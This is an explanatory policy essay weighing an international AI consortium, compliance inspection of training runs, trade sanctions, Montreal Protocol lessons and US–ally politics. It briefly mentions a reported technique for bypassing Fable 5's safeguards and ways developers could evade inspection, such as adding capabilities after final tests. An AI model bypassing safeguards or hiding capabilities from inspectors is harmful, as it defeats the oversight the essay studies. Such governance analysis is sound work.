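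MacAskill's draft treaty requires that nobody can realistically alter the project's own models into unsafe ones. If the project demanded the same of every company it approved, it would in effect ban the publication of weights for most models above the threshold. That would have drawbacks for safety as well as for business. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

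The EU's nudification rule is more lenient because it holds developers responsible only for what people can do with a system without significant technical modification. This may be reasonable when the authorities can also prosecute whoever modifies the system, but it would be a poor rule for a capability that could cause a catastrophe before anyone identified the person responsible.

### Leaks from the project

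Someone could also steal the consortium's own models. A thief who copied the weights would not need a training run, so the compute threshold would be irrelevant. MIRI's draft argues for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments have to control the running of models as well as their training. Under both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, the consortium would eventually build very advanced systems, and these would be the models it most needed to protect from theft.

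In his design note for Forethought, MacAskill argues that a monopoly would make it easier to secure the weights and that governments could help with security, but that involving more countries could make it harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each founding country has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with one country and about 60% with nine (1 − 0.98⁴⁵). The founders could reduce this risk by sharing votes and profits widely but letting very few people near the weights.

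Hausenloy and colleagues suggest something similar, with broad membership of the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research. They would isolate the facility's computers from the internet, divide staff into separate groups and check their backgrounds. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

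### Checking compliance

MIRI's draft agreement has the stricter aim of halting progress towards superintelligence, but a consortium could borrow its methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would check compliance in several steps.

Enforcers would first find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips as they left the factories, which is practical because few companies make them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would work out whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access at first, but tamper-resistant monitoring built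 into the chips might later reduce the number of inspections.

Under the assumptions in the table above, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the main ban. But it could perform 10²² operations in about two weeks. Somebody could therefore carry out runs that legally required approval without owning enough chips to attract an inspector.

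MacAskill's much higher threshold would make inspection easier. Inspectors would look for clusters of perhaps 230,000 H100s, or fewer newer chips. Such clusters are hard to hide because they cost so much and use so much electricity. A company could split a training run between several sites or make it last longer, but it would still need a very large number of chips.

Counting chips would show only that a training run was large. To apply the other half of MacAskill's rule, inspectors would have to examine the training data, the tasks the model practised and its test results. Repeated tests could show whether the model was getting better at AI research, but the company could add that skill after the final test, so inspectors would need to keep checking the model while the company used it.

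Research is harder to inspect than chips. MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes advanced training more efficient, because better methods could get around a limit on computation. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so these checks may be feasible. But researchers could reasonably object to governments monitoring their work, and MIRI concedes that parts of its plan could help an authoritarian government.

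Closer inspection also increases the risk of leaks. An inspector who can examine a model's training may learn valuable methods, and rival countries would want to send their own inspectors. MIRI lists the exposure of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan. The project could let inspectors run agreed tests on secure computers without taking away the weights or the code, but they would have to trust that the computers were running the real model.

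### Cutting violators off from AI trade

MacAskill's draft treaty relies on trade to influence countries outside the project. A country stays in good standing if it verifiably has not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It can then buy access to the project's models, trade in products developed with AI and receive part of the profits. If members vote that it is no longer in good standing, it loses these benefits and they cut it off from all AI-related trade.

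Losing a share of the profits would not by itself deter many governments. If the project earned $100 billion a year and 150 countries were in good standing, the 5% of the equity that is divided equally would pay each of them about $33 million a year. Large countries would get considerably more from the 5% divided by population. A government willing to spend $7 billion on chips would hardly change its plans for $33 million. It would care much more about losing access to the best models.

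Members would also have to agree on what counts as AI-related trade. Chips and access to models are easy to identify, but a new medicine or a car is harder to classify because the manufacturer may have used AI to design it. If companies come to use AI for most of their work, cutting off all AI-related trade would amount to a general embargo and would hurt members' exporters too. Members could start by restricting chips, chipmaking equipment and access to models, and extend the restrictions only if those failed.

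MIRI's draft agreement would also increase pressure in stages. Governments would start with export controls and diplomacy, then move to economic sanctions, and could take other measures to disrupt a project that continued. This would give a country several chances to stop, but a training run can finish within months, perhaps before sanctions do much harm.

Trade restrictions have worked elsewhere, such as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade in chemicals that destroy ozone. But they depend on the target having no good alternative supplier. The United States' refusal to launch satellites that competed with Intelsat became ineffective once Europe had its own rocket. Several countries essential to chipmaking would be founders of Intelsat for AGI, so the members could start with a similar advantage. The threat of restrictions would be weakest against a country such as China, where companies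 already train models close to the frontier. Members could make its next training run slower and more expensive, but they could not take away the models and chips it already had.

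## Do payments and bans work better together?

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined bans on those chemicals with trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries that stopped using them. A consortium for AI could similarly combine bans with funding and guaranteed markets.

In principle, each instrument can make the others more effective. A ban on a product creates a market for substitutes. Payments compensate countries for accepting the ban, and trade restrictions penalize those that stay outside. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, all at once. Achieving only some of these is easy. The UN's framework convention on climate change had almost every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it did not require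 anyone to cut emissions.

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill says he thinks companies might end up better off than they are now if they received subsidies and could buy equity in the joint project, as well as profiting from permitted research. He also argues that countries outside the project would have less reason to build their own AI industries if they had access to many advanced systems, and that they would have more to lose by upsetting the arrangement.

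The instruments can also conflict. A company with a grant for automated safety research may need its models to have skills that a ban removes. A consortium that has promised to buy a product for ten years may hesitate to ban it if it proves dangerous. Subsidies to frontier developers could pay for the general research that the members want to slow down.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1987, American companies sold more than $500 million worth of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, foam, spray cans and cleaning electronics. The country had over $128 billion of equipment that relied on them, and industry argued that no affordable alternatives existed, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

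The original agreement covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. In 1990 and 1992 the members tightened the schedule, requiring rich countries to stop almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010. When the members adopted a faster schedule for a listed chemical at their meeting, it bound all of them six months later, without a new round of ratification. Each limit applied to a group of chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, so a country could start by cutting those easiest to replace.

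Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. According to Brack, a trade policy researcher, non-members were exempt if they could show they were keeping to the limits.

The Protocol's members also threatened to restrict products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped this idea in 1993 because detecting traces of the chemicals would be very expensive and sometimes impossible. MacAskill's draft treaty would face the same problem if it cut off trade in goods designed with AI.

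The payments came through the Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to create in 1990. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost to a developing country of giving up the chemicals. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves projects, and a vote passes only with two thirds of each group. Neither group can therefore decide alone what to fund, whereas the United States could in Intelsat for AGI.

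The Multilateral Fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for India and China. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund reports eliminating 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer. It therefore paid out about $7,600 for each tonne, although some of the money went to training, government offices and work on other gases.

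Worldwide production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021). IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) reports that the world has almost entirely phased out nearly 100 gases, including replacements for CFCs. That slightly overstates the progress, because in July 2026 the protocol's members were still completing the phase-out of one group of replacements, HCFCs, and reducing another, HFCs, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

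HCFCs and HFCs replaced CFCs, but HCFCs still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, and HFCs are potent greenhouse gases. An AI consortium might likewise promote an application that later needs restrictions, which is a reason to avoid very long purchase commitments.

### What each part contributed

Scholars disagree about whether the ban led to the substitutes or the substitutes made the ban possible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed the agreement set off the search for substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that American manufacturers had already begun switching, so the agreement was largely in their interest.

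Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 leading substitutes for CFCs, and comparing them with counts for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. Patenting rose gradually from 1989, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would probably have patented those all at once when governments signed the agreement.

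Dugoua knew of no research grants or subsidies for the substitutes, so the prospect of a ban seems to have created enough demand by itself. But chemists had known about the molecules for decades, though companies still had to test whether they were safe, find ways to make them and adapt equipment to use them. Like the vaccine AMC, the Protocol is better evidence that guaranteed demand can bring a known technology into use than that it can produce a completely new one.

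The ban also left companies free to choose their own solutions. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont expected technologies without fluorocarbons to replace about a third of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it expected them to replace almost half. Some electronics companies switched to cleaning with water. Texas Instruments changed its production process so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning, saving over $300,000 a year. An AMC for a better chemical solvent would not have paid for these solutions.

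The payments mattered more for membership. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, even though they had ten extra years to comply and faced trade restrictions if they stayed out. India and China made clear that they would join only with adequate financial help. The OECD concludes that the Fund was critical to bringing in both, and that the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else. It also warns that nobody can separate the effects precisely. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to join to both the promised payments and the country's shrinking export market.

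South Korea is the best evidence that the trade restrictions worked. It could probably have produced all the CFCs it needed, and it expected switching away from them to cost much more than the Fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to countries that might stop buying them. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, a year before members gave up on restricting goods made with CFCs, so the threat may have helped even though members could not have carried it out.

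Membership did not reduce consumption immediately. Between 1986 and 1994 China's consumption of CFCs and halons almost doubled and India's almost tripled, as the rules for developing countries allowed. An AI agreement that gave some members ten extra years to comply might let them build the systems it was supposed to prevent.

### Where AI differs from CFCs

The Montreal Protocol initially covered eight chemicals that a laboratory could identify. AI has no equally clear list of dangerous capabilities. It is more like the industry the Protocol regulated in having only a few companies at the frontier, at least until training becomes cheaper.

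The biggest difference from the CFC ban is that most of the tools MacAskill wants to encourage aren't substitutes for automated AI research. A family that can't buy a refrigerator with CFCs will buy one with another coolant, but a company that can't automate its AI research has no reason to buy an outbreak-forecasting tool instead. Banning automated AI research would therefore create little demand for these tools, and the consortium would have to pay for most of them separately.

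But a ban could create demand for ways to comply with it. If members prohibited the release of models that help people design pathogens, every developer would need reliable tests and safeguards. The consortium could fund early research on these tools and tighten the ban as they improved, much as the Protocol's members brought forward their deadlines.

Giving up CFCs was also fairly cheap, because the substitutes did nearly the same job. A government that gave up automated AI research might believe it was losing trillions of dollars and a military advantage. Payments on the scale of the Fund's $5.14 billion over 35 years would hardly compensate for that. Access to the project's best models might be enough, but the more useful those models were, the more damage a member could do by misusing them.

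Scientists can check compliance with the Protocol by measuring the air. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, recently increased from China. The Fund still decided in July 2026 to support pilot projects for better atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). A secret AI training run releases nothing comparable into the air that scientists could measure.

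### A payment that encouraged pollution

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell those credits to polluters in rich countries.

Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned a factory 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that the destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At that price, a factory could spend less than €11,700 to destroy a tonne of this waste and earn over €280,000 from the credits.

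The factories therefore had a reason to produce more waste. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant with 1.5% waste has 150 tonnes to destroy, worth about 1.8 million credits. If it lets the waste rise to 3%, it can earn twice as many credits. To prevent this, the rules limited each plant's credits according to its past production and waste. But the scheme was announced in 2003 and the limits took account of production through 2004, so managers had time to raise their figures.

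Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it. The credit rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant the plants made. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a large rise in waste gases at two Russian plants after they began earning credits in 2008.

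The total effect on emissions is less certain. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) examined 12 projects in China and Mexico. In its middle scenario, the plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of reductions that were not real, but also made 5,941 tonnes of real reductions without credit, because the limits on their credits stayed fixed while production would have grown. Under other assumptions about that growth, the results ranged from a net increase of 7,977 tonnes to a net decrease of 34,000. The European Union stopped its companies from using these credits after April 2013.

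The scheme was an expensive way to reduce emissions, even if it did not increase them overall. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying directly for the destruction equipment, which would cost less if the payment covered only the plants' expenses. That would be closer to how the Multilateral Fund pays for compliance.

### Paying developers to give up dangerous capabilities

A consortium that paid companies to remove dangerous capabilities could make the same mistake. Suppose it paid developers that filter their training data, as Moonshot did, for each percentage point their model's score fell on a hacking test. A company could train a more dangerous model first and collect a larger payment for making it safer.

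Better information would not necessarily solve this. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, shows that a regulator may pay even when it knows that a company created a problem only to get the money. His argument concerns factories, but the same steps could apply to AI:

1. A company can spend $200 million on a model that would earn only $150 million from customers. The model could also help people make biological weapons, with an expected cost to society of $2 billion. Without a subsidy, the company does not build it.
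2. The consortium offers $300 million for removing such capabilities, which would cost this company $20 million. The company can now make a profit of $230 million ($150 million + $300 million − $200 million − $20 million), so it builds the model.
3. The consortium would like to refuse. But the company has already spent its $200 million and would rather sell the dangerous model than nothing. Paying $300 million is better for the consortium than accepting $2 billion of expected harm, so it pays.

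The company can foresee that the consortium will pay in the end, so it ignores any announcement that it won't. Repeating the game doesn't help in Calel's model, because companies do best by always producing and the regulator's best response is always to pay. While an AMC locks up a fund to guarantee payment, the consortium would need to bind itself not to pay, perhaps through a treaty clause that forbids it to pay for removing capabilities from any model trained after a certain date.

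An enforceable ban would also solve the problem, because the company would face a penalty for building the model. The consortium could then safely help with some compliance costs, such as shared tests. But paying companies to delete models would still be riskier than paying factories to burn HFC-23, which can't be recovered once burned. A company may keep a copy of the model, and its researchers will still know how to train another.

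### What racing does to safety payments

Most AI companies don't need subsidies to pursue general capabilities, because the commercial rewards are already large. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how these rewards affect how fast AI is developed. The "prize" in the title is commercial leadership, not a public award.

In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a constant share of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Slower development leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating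 a rival by 2.5.

| | Computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A lead does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of a lead so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. The model then calculates that a common rule, set to maximise the companies' joint value, would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and nearly stop capability research.

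The companies race because each counts only a third of the danger it adds and fears losing the prize. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the takeoff, by at least about 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Ending the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if racing has a 75% chance of catastrophe, but 69% if that chance is 25%. The companies' goals in the model also exclude revenue from customers during the takeoff. That revenue might give real companies a reason to move computing away from research.

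The model suggests that payments for safety would achieve much less without a limit on speed. If all three companies spent 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, they would respond by raising capability research to 75%, the most they could, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. A common limit alone would reduce it to 6%, and adding the extra safety work would reduce it to 4%, so the limit accounts for most of the reduction in this model.

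A limit that binds only one company is much weaker than one that binds them all. If one company cut its research to 0.06%, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. The risk would fall by only 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound everyone. A consortium that paid one developer to slow down might therefore get little for its money.

### When public rewards would speed up the race

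Gan did not study public rewards, but the model can help predict their effects. A large award for the first company to reach a general capability would add to the prize and speed up the race. If the prize tripled, the companies would put 95% of their computing into research and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81%.

An AMC for a forecasting tool could have a similar effect if the easiest way to win it was to build a better general model. But the $240 million offer considered earlier is probably too small to matter to the leading companies.

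Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would vote on who gets the right to build the consortium's AGI. That right would be a much larger public reward. If companies expected members to pick whichever company was ahead, they would have a strong reason to race until the vote. Members could reduce this incentive by choosing early or by letting several companies take part on similar terms.

Sharing rewards among companies would slow the race. If the three companies agreed in advance to split half of the prize equally, whoever won, the effect in Gan's model would be the same as halving the prize's share of the industry's total value. Capability research would fall to about 8% of computing, the takeoff would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. MacAskill's idea of letting outside companies buy equity in the joint project could work this way if the main competitors all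 held large stakes.

A public reward is most likely to redirect effort when it pays for work that general research does not supply, such as cleaning local health records or testing forecasts with the ministries that will use them. It should also remain available to companies that finish later, so that being first matters less. If chips are scarce, a contract could require a company to reserve some for the application, leaving fewer for capability research. But a profitable contract might help the company buy more chips, so the consortium would still need to limit how the company used them.

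## Would governments and AI companies join?

A consortium would have little to steer if the leading countries and companies stayed out. The United States is the hardest member to attract, because its companies are ahead and its government might prefer to stay ahead alone.

### What the United States would gain

In his design note for Forethought, MacAskill lists advantages that an international project would give the United States and a national one could not. Other countries would share the cost. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help because they would have less reason to fear that the United States would become wholly dominant. The best American researchers might also be more willing to join and accept strict security. Members could give the project priority for advanced chips, encourage chipmakers to expand, and refuse to supply countries that broke the rules. Allies would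 probably see the project as more legitimate.

How much the United States would save depends on what it would otherwise do. Under MacAskill's equity split, its partners would pay $422 billion of a $1 trillion training run, a large saving if Washington has already decided to pay for the run itself. But private investors finance American AI now, so joining could cost the government $578 billion that it doesn't currently spend. The chip argument has a similar weakness, because the United States has begun to secure its supplies through a group that gives allies no votes over AI. Talent and legitimacy are harder to get without a consortium.

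MacAskill expects American leaders to weigh these benefits according to how powerful they think AI will become. If they expect something like electricity or the internet, sharing costs will matter more to them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the economy might double in a year, they would accept much larger costs, and allies would take greater risks to avoid being left behind. He thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they will more likely expect something like electricity or the internet.

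President Trump seems to be in the first group. At the United Nations in September 2026, he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and dismissed both, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

### What allies could threaten

MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make if the United States went ahead alone. The most serious is to withhold chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only current supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

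This threat is weaker without Taiwan, home to the other irreplaceable supplier, the chip manufacturer TSMC. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to take part, and Taiwan would be unlikely to join a boycott because it relies on American military support.

An equipment boycott would also become less effective as AGI approaches, which is when MacAskill expects extreme threats to become more plausible. If AGI were five years away, American companies might miss several generations of chips, but if it were six months away, they would probably build AGI with chips they already had.

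Closing markets to American AI is easier to do gradually, for example through taxes or purchasing rules, which makes the threat more believable. But a country that carried out the threat would also hurt itself, because its hospitals and businesses would lose tools they use. Governments might take that risk to keep their access to American models, but they seem less likely to take it for a vote on how someone else's AGI behaves.

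Other items on the list are not credible at present. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands have all joined an American-led group that protects AI supply chains, so a threat to supply China instead would reverse their policy. Allies could ban their citizens from working on American projects, but many of those researchers might stay in America. Cyberattacks or strikes on American data centres would be acts of war against the country that protects most of these allies.

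MacAskill concedes that many of these threats seem far-fetched today. He argues that they might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still control most decisions. But an American president might not consider it little, because under MacAskill's design the United States would also put half the computing abroad, give foreign leaders access to kill switches, and share control over when to deploy a model.

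### How AI differs from satellites

In the 1960s the US government created COMSAT to represent the United States in Intelsat. To set up a consortium for AI, it would have to persuade, buy out or compel companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Private ownership therefore makes a consortium harder to start, though it could become less of an obstacle if the cost of computing, the demand for electricity or the military importance of AI draws governments in. Governments also had decades of experience with telephone and telegraph networks when Intelsat was founded, whereas Forethought estimated in 2025 that they had been seriously involved in regulating AGI for perhaps one or two years.

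Military uses also make the technology harder to share. Forethought notes that American arms-export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite systems. Forethought proposes giving a few founders full access to the technology and everyone else a more limited version.

The United States may also refuse to let other countries limit how it uses AI. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Having rejected these conditions from an American supplier, the government is unlikely to accept them from a foreign voting bloc.

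The United States depends on allied chip suppliers, which gives it a reason to negotiate and gives the allies a chance of better terms than Europe got in 1964. But this dependence could also slow the talks. The Europeans settled quickly partly because they had no technology of their own to fall back on, and countries with more bargaining power may hold out for longer.

The possible gains from AGI are also far larger, which makes joining more attractive for allies than for the United States. Suppose AGI would be worth $10 trillion. An ally with 2% of the equity would receive $200 billion, and might accept poor voting terms in return. The United States would compare its 52% share with the whole amount, which it would keep if it built AGI alone. Leaving costs aside, it would gain from joining only if a joint project were almost twice as likely to succeed as a national one (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.92).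 If it thought its own project had a better than 52% chance of success, no joint project could match the expected return.

A larger total does not change this ratio, and it makes any cost savings less important. But governments do not have to value money this way. If half of the gains would make a country many times richer, its leaders might give up the rest to reduce the risk of a war or of losing control of the technology.

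### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the United States showed its allies how easily it could cut off their access to AI. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with safeguards to stop people from using its hacking skills. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an order restricting both models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic said this forced it to switch off both models for everyone, and it did so that night.

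Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that officials had told it of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that people could probably get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The department first allowed the models' release to selected partners. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that it then withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

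European governments treated the episode as a warning about dependence. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the order a further reason for Europe to strengthen its "technological sovereignty", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said access to AI was essential to any debate about national security and sovereignty, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, which cites Politico.

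The shutdown gives allies more reason to want guaranteed access, but less reason to trust an American guarantee. It also exposes a gap in the design of Intelsat for AGI. Under a similar order, copying a model to a data centre in Germany or letting a Japanese engineer work on it in California would be an export. The United States could therefore stop much of the project's work without winning a vote. A treaty would have to exempt the project from such controls, and Congress would probably have to write the exemption into American law.

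Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. This supports MacAskill's point about talent, although a consortium of American allies would reassure Dutch researchers more than Chinese ones.

### What Washington offers its allies instead

The Trump administration already has an international group for AI, Pax Silica, which it announced in 2025 to secure chips, minerals, energy and other supplies. In June 2026, The National listed 20 member countries and the European Union. The members included seven of the nine founders that MacAskill proposes for Intelsat for AGI, all except Canada and New Zealand. Through Pax Silica, the United States gets much of the supply security that MacAskill lists among the benefits of his plan, without having to offer its partners shares in AGI or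 votes over it.

That month, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI "opportunity" at a Pax Silica event. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which seems to be the same text, commits the signatories to entrepreneurship, trusted collaboration and fair competition. When The National asked about the restrictions on Anthropic, the State Department said that American dominance and protecting critical technologies were compatible.

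The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is closer to a fund for applications. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data services, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and other help. The order mentions education, health care and agriculture as possible uses. A country that wants an AI system for its clinics may therefore get American help without joining a consortium. But the programme exists to spread American technology, so its officials have no particular reason to favour applications that companies neglect.

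The administration has relied on promises for safety. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models are to monitor them for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to make these steps law.

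The accord could help a consortium later, because outside auditors would need many of the same tests as treaty inspectors. But it does not ban any capability or training run, and it gives other governments no role. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. While he holds that view, the United States is very unlikely to join anything like Intelsat for AGI.

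### What other governments have asked for

The day before that speech, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

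Reports differ on how many countries signed. The original list has 22 names, but two signatories are from Finland and one is the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21, perhaps by counting Finland twice.

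Only four of the eight allies in MacAskill's founding group signed the statement: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Eight of the 20 signatories also belong to Pax Silica, so they evidently think they can work with Washington on chips while asking for international oversight. But the statement proposes an institution to check AI, and does not cover building AI jointly or paying for applications.

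Other allies prefer their own initiatives. Britain wants to broker an agreement when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. France published a separate declaration in November, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but the French safety group CeSIA said it had no effective means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). In 1964 the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. MacAskill thinks allies should again form a coalition before they approach the United States, but so far they have three overlapping initiatives instead.

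Meanwhile, senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. After Trump met President Xi Jinping four days later, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary told Voice of America that the leaders met again in November and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

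These talks could make a ban more effective, since China is the country the allies would find hardest to stop with trade restrictions. They could also leave the allies with less influence, because Washington has less need to offer Germany or Japan a vote if the two leading countries can agree on limits alone.

### A consortium without the United States

Allies could also start a consortium without the United States. In November 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published a blueprint for a multinational project among "AI bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that would pool their resources to develop advanced AI.

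The first obstacle is cost. Leicht estimates it at $500 billion over four years, so ten equal partners would each have to pay $12.5 billion a year. Rich countries could afford that, but the largest American companies would still outspend them several times over.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, The Decoder collected statements from European researchers, who disagreed about such a project. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe Europe could develop models to compete with Fable 5. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen noted that Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked large data centres.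 Germany's power generation had dropped to its 1985 level.

The sceptics have the stronger case that a project would not match American models soon, but it could still be useful. MacAskill suggests that an "Airbus for AGI" could serve as a bargaining threat, and that allies could buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project. A model a year or two behind the frontier would also give the allies something to use if Washington cut them off again.

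Paying for applications would be much easier. If twenty countries each contributed $50 million a year, they would have $1 billion a year, enough for several advance commitments like the $240 million one for outbreak forecasting, as well as grants for local data and testing. They would not need a frontier model, a treaty with the United States or agreement on what to ban. Even countries that could not agree on AGI might agree to buy a tool that helps their health ministries.

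Their main weakness would be dependence on foreign models. An outbreak-forecasting tool that produces monthly figures might survive an 18-day shutdown, but a system that helps doctors in emergency wards would not. The buyers could require each supplier to show that its product works with at least two models, one of them an open-weight model that the buyers host themselves. No one else could switch off the buyers' copy, though it would slowly become outdated. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, and he thought Europe would need several providers of its own.

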